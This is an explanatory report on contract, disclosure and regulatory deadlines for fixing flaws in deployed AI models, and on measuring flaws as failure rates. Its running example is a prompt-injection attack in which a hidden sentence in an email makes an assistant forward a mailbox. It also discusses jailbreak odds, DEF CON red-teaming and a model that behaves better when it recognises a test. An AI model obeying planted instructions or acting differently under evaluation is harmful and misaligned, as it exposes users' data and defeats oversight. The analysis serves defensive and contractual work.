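# Response-time obligations for flaws in deployed AI models

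## Response-time obligations and what software vendors owe

A response-time obligation is a duty to react to a reported fault within a stated period. Such duties are common in information technology. Companies that buy business software often negotiate a support contract that sets how soon the vendor must respond when something breaks. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually give its maker a set number of days before they publish it. Some governments have begun to set deadlines of hours or days in cybersecurity law.

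Companies that develop AI models now sell to many of the same customers as software vendors, usually through hosted services, where the model runs on the company's own computers and customers send it requests over the internet. It is unsettled whether these companies should owe anyone a response within a set time when a serious flaw turns up in a model already in use. Vendors of ordinary software owe a good deal less than some people assume when they argue for such a deadline by analogy. They reason that software vendors must repair serious faults within set times and AI models are software, so the makers of AI models should meet set times too.

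### The parties and the parts of a clause

The provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others. The deployer is a customer that builds the model into its own product or work. For example, a firm that sells office software might connect a provider's hosted model to an email assistant. The firm is the deployer, and the office workers who use the assistant are end users. Bystanders are people the system affects although they never chose to use it, in this case anyone who has ever written to those workers.

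Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden in an incoming message makes an AI email assistant forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The assistant has a flaw, meaning conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit safety, security or similar policy, even if nobody has been harmed yet. If an attacker uses the hidden sentence and a mailbox leaks, there is also an incident, meaning an event in which harm, loss or a policy breach has already happened. Under some rules, a flaw is enough to start the response period. Others require an incident, or at least evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

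The deployer pays the provider and can try to write a deadline for fixing faults into their contract. The office worker deals with the deployer, or with an employer who deals with the deployer, and typically has no agreement with the provider. The bystander has no agreement with anyone in the chain, so a deadline that protects bystanders has to come from law or voluntary practice.

A response-time clause has four working parts:

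- The trigger is the event that starts the clock, such as receipt of a report or confirmation of the flaw.
- The severity level is the grade that somebody assigns to the flaw, which decides which deadline applies.
- The deadline is a length of time together with the act that must happen before the time runs out.
- The remedy is whatever the other side gets if the act does not happen in time.

A clause for the email assistant might require the provider to disable the assistant's ability to send mail within four hours (deadline) of receiving a report (trigger) that strangers can extract customer data (top severity level). If the provider failed to do so, it would refund the deployer a tenth of that month's fee (remedy).

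A customer learns very little from "a four-hour response time" unless the contract names what the provider must do within those four hours. Containment, such as disabling outgoing mail, stops or limits harm without removing the flaw. A repair removes the flaw or makes it occur less often than an agreed limit. A provider might contain a flaw in minutes but need months to repair it.

Deadlines for software faults come from four sources. Customers can negotiate them in contracts. Researchers impose them through a disclosure norm, by announcing when they will publish. Legislatures enact them in statutes. Regulators or industry bodies require organisations that run software to install patches within a set number of days. These patching rules mostly do not bind the vendor, though people sometimes cite them as if they did.

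### Support contracts

Software contracts usually put time promises in a service-level agreement (SLA), the part that sets measurable levels of service and the consequences if the vendor misses them. Dunne's (2019) book chapter for lawyers who negotiate cloud contracts, *Demystifying Service-Level Agreements and Avoiding the "Gotchas"*, described three common measures: availability (the share of time that the service works), response time (how quickly a page or log-in loads), and incident response and resolution. Only the third concerns faults. An email assistant that leaks mailboxes all month can still have perfect availability and excellent response times.

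Dunne divided the vendor's duty to deal with faults in time into four parts: the time until it acknowledges the problem, the effort it will put in, the time until an acceptable workaround, and the time until the final fix. He then gave a sample clause with the following tiers.

| Severity level | Vendor acknowledges within | Status updates | Target resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 30 minutes | Hourly | 2 hours |
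| 2 | 2 hours | Every 3 hours | 1 business day |
| 3 | 1 business day | Once per business day | 5 business days |
| 4 | 2 business days | Once per month | Next release |

The sample clause sets a two-hour target for resolving the worst errors, but Dunne's own comments show that it guarantees much less than a fix in that time. He told customers' lawyers to pin down what "target" means and whether "resolution" requires a permanent fix or only a workaround. The resolution targets also cover only errors for which the vendor is responsible, while the duties to acknowledge errors and send updates apply to every reported error. Optional wording in the sample requires the vendor only to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the times in the table. Dunne warned that under this wording, a vendor that misses those times can reply that it made the efforts and did not breach the contract.

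Under the clause, a vendor handling the mailbox leak could answer within 20 minutes, send an update every hour for three weeks and still have no fix, without breaking any firm promise. This is hardly dishonest, because a vendor controls how many people staff its support desk and can safely promise a quick answer, but it cannot know in advance how long an unfamiliar fault will take to diagnose.

Dunne wrote the clause as a teaching example and told readers not to treat it as a recommendation. It shows how these clauses work but is poor evidence of how often vendors sign each version. He did report that many vendors offer service-level objectives instead of agreements, and that many argue there is no real difference. An objective can include the same numbers and monitoring, and may even require the vendor to analyse the cause of a failure, but the vendor does not promise to meet the service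 level or to give meaningful compensation for missing it. Dunne's advice also applies mainly to customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate. A small deployer that accepts a provider's standard terms gets whatever response times those terms contain, if any.

Who sets a fault's severity level matters nearly as much as the response times. Vendors under pressure often suggest that the two sides agree on the severity of each fault. Dunne advised against this because by the time they agree that a fault belongs in the top tier, the customer has lost much of that tier's benefit, and a stalemate favours the vendor.

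The usual remedy for a missed service level is a service credit, a fee reduction set in advance. Dunne also recommended a right to terminate, which his sample allows after failures in three consecutive months or in any five months out of twelve. He acknowledged that termination does little for a customer who depends on the service and wants it to work. Ordinary termination clauses are even less useful because they give the vendor time to cure each breach, so the service can alternate indefinitely between poor performance and brief recovery.

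Response-time obligations can also have gaps when a product depends on several suppliers. Vendors commonly exclude failures caused by third parties, and Dunne described whether a vendor may exclude its own subcontractors as a frequent point of negotiation. This exclusion could be especially important for AI products. If the office-software firm promises its customers a fix in a day but only the model's provider can make the fix, the firm needs either the exclusion or a matching promise from the provider. Lawyers call a term that a supplier must pass on to its own suppliers a flow-down. Without one, the deadline the end customer negotiated doesn't bind the only company able to meet it.

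### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Outsiders who have no contract with the vendor find many software flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the details after a set period. This gives the vendor time to confirm the flaw and prepare a patch, and users time to install it. If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes anyway when the period ends. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day period in 2014, and 90 days became a familiar deadline across the industry.

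The vendor has not agreed to the 90-day disclosure deadline. The finder makes the promise, which is to keep the flaw private for a limited time. The vendor owes no fix on day 90 and pays nobody if it has none, but it does face embarrassment, worried customers and attackers who can now read about the flaw. This pressure is not an obligation, but it can be considerable, and it protects end users and bystanders as well as paying customers, which a contract does not do.

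In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sharply shortened its disclosure deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies the new deadlines to reports the company sends on or after January 1, 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

| Step | Old period | New period |
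|---|---|---|
| Publish a flaw of high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalate to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Share full technical details once a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

An outside coordinator is a third party that brokers contact between the finder of a flaw and the vendor (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The wait between releasing a patch and publishing the full details gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

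Anthropic reasoned that the older policies depended on two assumptions, that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug while the vendor worked on it. "Neither assumption holds today," the company wrote. Models can help write the fix, and if one model can find a bug, somebody running another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic reported more of this rediscovery as models improve, but its announcement doesn't give a rate. If the company is right, a long private window mostly protects attackers who have already found the bug.

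*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) provides some independent support for this. It quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents could find an exploit before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the bug was about. This is one developer's experience, but if a rumour is enough to find an exploit, the private period may end when the first careless message about the bug leaks, however many days the policy allows.

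The policy makes exceptions for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical specification. Anthropic will work out a timeline for these with the vendor. The new periods also do not apply to AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and Zorz noted that the company did not name a deadline for them. To ease the load on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, Anthropic promised to send guidance with each report, include a patch or mitigation where possible, and agree on a pace before sending a large batch to one project.

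The announcement shows how little a disclosure period guarantees. Anthropic had still not disclosed serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its existing policy set a 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz pointed out that those flaws had already outlasted a period three times as long. The maintainers had missed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic had not enforced it on time.

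Anthropic acts in the policy as the finder of flaws, and the periods set no deadline for it to repair its own models, including Claude. A customer might ask why volunteers should get 30 days for a serious flaw while a well-funded provider names no deadline for itself. A provider's best answer is that the two jobs differ. A maintainer usually has to correct a few lines of code whose effect can be checked, and may get a draft of the correction with the report, whereas no one can edit a sentence inside a trained model to stop it obeying hidden instructions in email. This difference justifies a different deadline but is a much weaker reason to have none, especially for containment, because a hosted provider, unlike a maintainer, can get a change to every customer by changing its own servers.

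### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The clearest statutory source of response-time obligations for software vendors is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of products with digital elements, including connected devices and software. The Act sets strict reporting duties but only a loose duty to repair.

An annex to the Act requires manufacturers to address and remediate vulnerabilities "without delay" in relation to the risks they pose, but it sets no fixed deadline. A manufacturer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether taking two months to fix a difficult fault counts as delay. Most of the Act, including this repair duty, applies from December 11, 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). From then on, the Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

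The reporting duties came first. They have applied since September 11, 2026, and on that day ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the online platform through which manufacturers file their reports. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the steps for a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
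2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a notification with general information and an initial assessment.
3. No later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, it sends a final report.

For a severe incident the first two steps are the same, and the final report falls due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The 14-day deadline applies to the final report, not the repair, and begins when a fix or mitigation exists. A manufacturer that takes a year to produce one can therefore file its final report two weeks after that and still meet this deadline. The duty to report begins only when the manufacturer learns that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, which ENISA defines as having reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The researcher's discovery about the email assistant, however alarming,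 would not trigger that duty until somebody attacked a mailbox and the manufacturer learned of it.

The reports go to the national computer security response team for the manufacturer's main establishment and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. The response team shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours. The fixed deadlines therefore apply to reports to public authorities, and customers and bystanders benefit indirectly, through those authorities.

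According to ENISA, the duties cover products placed on the market before December 2027, and they apply to an old vulnerability if the manufacturer learns of its exploitation after September 11, 2026. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Act, which Jones Day describes as non-binding but likely to steer the authorities that enforce the rules. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that software counts as a product with digital elements if users obtain it and run it on their own side, but not if it runs remotely and they only access it. The Act therefore covers a phone app but not a web application.

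An exception applies to products split between the user's device and remote servers. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* lists three conditions under which the remote part counts as part of the product: the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. These conditions apply regardless of who operates the servers.

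These tests give uneven results for AI models. If a provider offers its own assistant as a downloadable app that is useless without the provider's model in the data centre, all three conditions seem to be met, and the model probably falls within the Act as part of the app. If the same provider sells the same model as a hosted service that programmers call from their own code, the customer merely accesses remote software, and the service probably falls outside the Act. The office-software firm's assistant may be a covered product, but the firm did not develop the model and nobody developed it under the firm's responsibility, so the Act seems not to count the flawed model as part of the product. The Act is therefore least likely to apply where a deployer most needs its provider to respond within a fixed time. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is closer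 to being covered because it runs on the user's own machines.

Other European laws fill part of the gap. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) names two that apply to hosted services: NIS2, a directive on network and information security that covers digital service providers, and DORA, a regulation on the technology that financial firms depend on.

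### Patch deadlines that bind the users of software

The most exact repair times in public rules have a different addressee. In the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives to federal civilian agencies. On June 10, 2026 it issued BOD 26-04, which replaced broad patching targets with a calculation based on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
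- Is the vulnerability on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total or only partial control of the system?

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that if all four answers are the worst possible, an agency has three days to fix the vulnerability and must also check the system for signs that someone has already broken in. A low-risk vulnerability can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the deadlines set in days range from 3 to 60, and that taking a system off the internet changes its deadline, so containment can give an agency more time for repair.

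CISA gave agencies 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to begin meeting these times. A CISA official told reporters that at one large agency CISA had analysed, 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA officials cited a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully remediated 26 percent of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to full resolution had risen to 43 days. Under the earlier directive, BOD 22-01 of 2021, agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize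 Security Patches Based on Risk*.

CISA also sets deadlines for particular emergencies. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday, October 27, 2026, reports one such order about the programming language behind a large share of websites. The deadline applied to the agencies that run PHP, and CISA set none for the volunteers and companies that maintain it.

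The payment industry works the same way. Its Data Security Standard, which card companies enforce through contracts, requires merchants and payment processors to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release, however long the vendor took to write them.

BOD 26-04 binds federal agencies. It binds a contractor directly only if the contract says so, but it orders agencies to review their contracts for changes they may need. Cloud services that hold agency data are in scope, and IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) stresses that the agency using the service is responsible for compliance. The agency therefore has good reason to pass the deadline on to the company that can meet it.

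FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for use by the US government, announced in June that every certified service must follow new vulnerability rules from December 7, six months earlier than planned (FedRAMP, 2026). Services that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The rules require cloud companies to remediate known exploited vulnerabilities on the timelines in BOD 26-04 unless they have valid technical reasons not to. Full repair is not compulsory if a company mitigates a vulnerability enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system over the internet.

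Even here, many of the deadlines treat the cloud company as a user of somebody else's software. In February 2026, for example, FedRAMP gave cloud companies until 5 p.m. on February 27 to apply updates for Cisco networking products, which Cisco had already released on its own schedule. But when a listed vulnerability is in software that the cloud company wrote itself, the deadline applies to the vendor. This is the closest any of these rules comes to setting a vendor a specific repair time. An AI provider that wants to sell a hosted model to US agencies under FedRAMP certification accepts such deadlines, at least for conventional security holes that have an official identifier. A model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in its input will often have no such identifier.

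### How much of the analogy stands

Software vendors owe responses within fixed times, but these deadlines mostly cover communication rather than repair. A customer with bargaining power can get an acknowledgement within 30 minutes and hourly updates, backed by service credits. European authorities can legally require a warning within 24 hours. For repair, a vendor typically owes a target negotiated with its customer, or a statutory duty to act "without delay" that has yet to take effect. It may also face a researcher who will publish the flaw on a known date. End users and bystanders hold almost none of these rights themselves. Most software vendors have never agreed to repair flaws for customers within a fixed number of days, so their practice doesn't support requiring AI providers to do so.

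It may still be reasonable to ask the provider of a hosted model to meet a deadline. Patching rules assume that the vendor writes the patch and the user installs it. Regulators set the deadline for the user because the user can leave a finished patch uninstalled for months. With a hosted model, neither the office-software firm nor its customers can install anything on the provider's servers. The duty that the rules place on whoever runs the software therefore falls naturally on the provider, who both writes it and runs it. A provider with no deadline would escape a duty that federal agencies and card merchants already have for the software they run.

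The argument is weaker for trained models, because a flaw in one may have no patch to install. Patch deadlines are tolerable because the patch usually exists before the deadline starts to run, and installing a finished update in three days is much easier than developing one in that time. The other option in the federal rules, taking the exposed system offline until a repair is ready, carries over most easily. The provider of the email assistant's model may be unable to say when the model will stop obeying hidden instructions, but it can say how soon it will warn the deployer, and the deployer can say how soon it will switch off outgoing mail.

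## What counts as a flaw in a deployed model

A provider and a deployer can agree on every deadline in a contract and still disagree about whether one applies. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually settle this by repeating the steps in the bug report and seeing whether the program fails again. A language model can answer a question terribly and then answer it well a minute later, and no sensible provider promises that every answer will be good. A response-time clause therefore has to define which bad behaviour counts as a flaw and how often it must happen for the deadline to apply.

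### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers publicly known security holes in software, defines a vulnerability as a problem that results from a weakness somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many complaints about AI models do not fit this definition. A hiring model can mark down women's applications, for instance, without anyone exploiting it. To cover such cases, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's "defined intent and scope". Intent is the model's stated purpose, including the performance its developer expects. Scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including known limitations. Both belong in the model card, a document that describes a model for its users.

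Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends on the provider's own documentation, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model but not in another. Cattell and colleagues compared Llama 2, which had an extensive model card, with a Mistral base model, whose card was sparse because the model was meant for other developers to build on. A sparse card makes few claims that a model could violate, so a provider can have fewer flaws by promising less.

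*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a single form for reporting flaws to many organisations at once, uses a broader definition. Under this definition, already applied to the email assistant, a system has a flaw as soon as a breach of policy is possible, and an incident occurs only once something has gone wrong. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security professionals call them a vulnerability, mainly when the threat is to software.

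Under the broader definition, a flaw does not have to be unexpected. An email assistant that obeys hidden instructions has a flaw even if its provider knows this and says so in the model card. The policy that a flaw breaches may also be implicit. This suits a reporting form, because accepting too many reports does little damage. An implicit policy is a poor basis for a financial penalty, though, because each side will remember it differently, so a contract needs an explicit one.

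The form sorts reports partly by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. The hidden sentence in an email is a vulnerability if nobody has used it yet. An assistant that sometimes invents meeting dates has a hazard, because this flaw can cause trouble without an attacker.

Researchers define these terms differently, so a contract should include its own definitions. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) uses "vulnerability" only for exploitable weaknesses and "hazard" for almost exactly what Cattell and colleagues call a flaw. It also treats a vulnerability as a property of the whole AI system. In its example, a model can produce unsafe images, but the application it runs in never asks it for images. That application has no vulnerability, although another customer's product built on the same model may have one.

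### Limitations, targets, misuse and disagreements

A known limitation is a weakness that the provider has disclosed and does not commit to fixing. Cattell and colleagues would let a vendor exclude known issues that it has no intention or ability to resolve within a year. This is fair to a customer who read the exclusion before buying, but much less fair if the provider can turn a flaw into a limitation by editing its documentation afterwards.

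*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants at the DEF CON hacking conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. One participant read the model card as supporting legal advice and showed OLMo giving it, sometimes with invented content. The panel of judges then changed the card to exclude legal advice, which gave users a useful warning but did not change the model. A contract can specify that the documentation in force on the day of signing applies, so that a later exclusion counts as a warning to the customer and not as a repair.

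A quality target is an average that the provider commits to reaching, such as accurate summaries 95 percent of the time, so it allows for errors in the other 5 percent. If accuracy drops to 93 percent, the provider has missed its target and may owe a service credit. Unless the summaries are of drug doses, the drop does not usually breach a safety or security policy or need an urgent response.

Customer misuse means using a model for something its documentation forbids. If a law firm files court papers written by a model whose documentation excludes legal work, the failure is largely the firm's. But misuse can also reveal a flaw if the provider promised to prevent it. A user who tricks a model into writing phishing emails is misusing it, but the model's compliance is also a flaw if the provider said it would refuse.

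Disagreements over values are the hardest to separate from flaws. Sidhpurwala and colleagues noted that the same output may offend some groups and not others, and that judgements change over time. The judges at DEF CON faced this problem when deciding which outputs were harmful, because a depiction of a religious figure can be taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. If the parties agreed on a written policy and the model breaks it, the model has a flaw, even if one side now dislikes the policy. If they never agreed on one, the customer is asking for different behaviour, and a repair deadline makes little sense because nobody could tell when the repair was finished.

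### Why a flaw is a rate

Models "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states", as Longpre and colleagues put it. This is because a language model writes text in small pieces, calculating a probability for each possible next piece and usually picking one partly at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and slightly different wording can change the probabilities. Safeguards added through training make a bad answer less likely but typically don't rule it out. The useful facts about a flaw are how often the bad answer appears, on which prompts, and at which settings.

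Testing each prompt once can miss intermittent failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, on the same prompts repeatedly. The model failed about 5.5 percent of the time even with deliberate randomness in word choice turned off. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number of repeats. The 5.5 percent figure comes from one model and one set of prompts, so it may not apply to others.

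Most of the 200 reports that participants submitted at DEF CON failed the first stage of review. The most common reason was that they showed one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. On the first day, the judges introduced prizes of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. They then received so many single-prompt jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that they stopped paying for them at the end of the day. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommended that reports about a model's outputs state how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts.

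A deployer can also use the failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. An assistant that handles a million messages a day and fails on one in a thousand will fail about a thousand times a day.

### The rule of three

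Testers often find no failures, but the model's true failure rate may still be above zero. If a model fails on a share *p* of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. For small rates, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

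Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. By this rule, 300 clean trials give a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1 percent. The first bound means that if the true rate were 1 percent or more, a run of 300 clean trials would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It is not an estimate of how often the model fails.

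Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers of trials as 299 and 2,995, and also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. The first column of results below is for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The second is for 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

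| True failure rate | Clean run in 520 trials | Clean run in 2,100 trials | Clean run in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on a public test set is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur argued against dismissing these tests as worthless, as some readers do, because the same arithmetic shows what a test does establish.

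### Five hard cases

A jailbreak that works one time in fifty is a flaw if the provider's policy is that the model refuses the content in question. A tester who tries it once has a 98 percent chance of seeing it fail and may close the report, but an attacker who can keep sending it has a 64 percent chance of success within 50 attempts and 95 percent within about 150. A contract that states the number of attempts can name such a jailbreak as a breach. For example, it might count any reported prompt that produces the forbidden content at least once in 200 tries, a condition a one-in-fifty jailbreak would meet 98 percent of the time.

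False statements at a published rate are a known limitation. If a provider publishes an error rate of 6 percent on a set of factual questions, a single wrong answer is within the terms of the sale, and a contract that made it a breach would put the provider in breach from the first day. A contract can treat a rate of 12 percent on the same questions as a breach if it specifies the questions and the published figure. McGregor and colleagues discussed two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs with cases that a language model had invented, and asked whether these reflected the known failure rate or a deeper problem. A customer who could have read the published rate can use it to answer that question, but the lawyers' clients and the court were harmed either way.

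A drift towards flattery is harder to classify, because no single answer may be wrong enough to complain about. After an update, a model might praise weak business plans a little more warmly and give up correct answers more readily when users push back. Some users will prefer this, so the disagreement is partly about values. A contract can cover the drift only if the parties chose a measure in advance, such as the share of test conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Without one, the drift is probably not a breach, even if users complain. The parties also need enough test conversations to detect a change. Kaur calculated that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1 percent. By the same formula, detecting a rise in flattery from 20 to 30 percent takes only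 about 230.

A serving bug is a fault in the software that runs the model on the provider's computers. The trained model is unchanged, but users get worse answers. This is the closest of the five to an ordinary software defect, because the provider has departed from a correct configuration. A contract can therefore define it as either a drop below an agreed quality score or a failure to run the named model version at its agreed settings. The provider can check the settings directly, but the deployer sees only the answers. Cattell and colleagues pointed out that users of hosted models often can't tell which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem after the vendor has fixed it. A deployer that wants to prove a serving bug should therefore run its own fixed set of questions regularly and keep the dated answers.

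A serving fault may also weaken safeguards. At DEF CON, the organisers had combined OLMo with a separate filter called WildGuard in a more permissive way than the judges expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, whereas a stricter setting would have inserted a refusal directly. This made jailbreaks easier. Providers normally compensate customers for missed quality targets with service credits, but a serving bug that disables a safety filter counts as a flaw.

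The last case is a bias that appears only in aggregate. Each rejection by a hiring model may look defensible until somebody compares thousands of them and finds that equally qualified applicants from one group do worse. Cattell and colleagues gave the example of a model that an independent auditor had verified as unbiased but that later turned out to be biased against a group the auditor had not examined. A contract can name a bias as a breach if it lists the groups, the measure and the permitted difference. The list will leave out groups that nobody thought of, so the deployer should also ask for a right to add groups later. No model will match a demographic target exactly, so if a card allows no error and is read strictly, every model would be in breach.

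### Writing a rate into a contract

For a clause based on a rate, both sides need to agree on at least the test set, the threshold and the sample size. If a contract promises that the email assistant will obey planted instructions in fewer than 1 percent of test messages, and the parties run 300 messages, then zero failures support the provider. Seven or more support the deployer, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent would fail that often only about 3 percent of the time. One to six failures prove neither side's case at the usual 95 percent standard.

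The contract therefore has to specify which party has the burden of proof. If the provider must produce a run with no failures, a model that fails on 0.5 percent of messages, half the promised rate, will still fail the test 78 percent of the time. If the deployer must produce seven failures, a model with twice the promised failure rate will pass about 60 percent of the time. Testing more messages reduces both errors and usually costs much less than a legal dispute.

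The parties also need to agree on what to count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur noted that the published figures do not show what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. That share is closer to what users experience, because they receive individual responses.

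Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so their results are less independent than the rule of three assumes. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25 and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, the full set carries about as much information as 880 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 0.34 percent.

A more basic problem is that the failure rate on a test set places no limit on the rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison does not show how well the sets represent real attacks. For everyday failures, a deployer can build a better test set from its own traffic, with private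 information removed, and keep part of it secret so that the provider cannot train on it.

### Attackers who search for the failure

This arithmetic assumes that failures occur at random, but attackers adjust each attempt according to how the assistant responded to the last one. A model might obey a planted instruction in only one message out of 100,000 and still offer no protection against someone who has found the right wording, because that person will use it in every message.

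A skilled human tester also bases each prompt on the reply to the last, and Kaur argued that a hundred prompts sent this way make up one trial. A provider that counts them as a hundred trials will claim far more certainty than it has. But a good campaign can provide much more evidence than a random prompt. In Kaur's illustration, a team can break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If that team tries and fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure if the question were whether a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. These success rates are invented, and to use the method, the parties to a contract would need to know how often the team succeeds against a model already known to be unsafe. Laboratories almost never publish that figure,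 and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use.

A security clause should therefore not rely only on an average rate. The contract can add that any reported input that works at a stated rate when repeated, such as the hidden sentence in the email, counts as a flaw regardless of the average on the agreed test set.

### The objection that error is inherent

In August 2026 the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the US federal government, objected to a proposed federal contract clause under which a language model "must be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that no available model can guarantee accurate output in all circumstances because factual error is an inherent limitation of the technology. The Coalition said an absolute duty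 would therefore make contractors liable for that limitation even when they had been diligent. It asked for a duty to use "commercially reasonable efforts" instead.

No finite test can show that a model's failure rate is zero, and even 3,000 trials without a failure leave room for a rate of 0.1 percent. But it does not follow that the vendor's duty should be to make reasonable efforts. Dunne's warning about ordinary support contracts applies here too, because a vendor that misses its target can reply that it made reasonable efforts.

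A threshold avoids both problems because it allows for errors and still gives the customer something to measure. Cattell and colleagues offered a sample statement for a model that detects malicious software, with a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement did not propose a threshold for truthfulness, but it came close elsewhere in the same comments. It complained that the clause's requirement for a "neutral, nonpartisan" model could not be tested, and it asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework.

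Defining a flaw by a measured failure rate has limits. Measured truthfulness depends on the questions asked, and a model can lower its rate of false statements by refusing to answer difficult ones. People can also disagree about which failures should count toward a threshold. In the stress tests that produced the formula for expected failures, one model gave incoherent answers 6.1 percent of the time while another failed to refuse 14.14 percent of the time, so the comparison between them depended on which behaviour the testers counted. Very rare disasters require unmanageably large samples. If a model fails on average once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5 percent.

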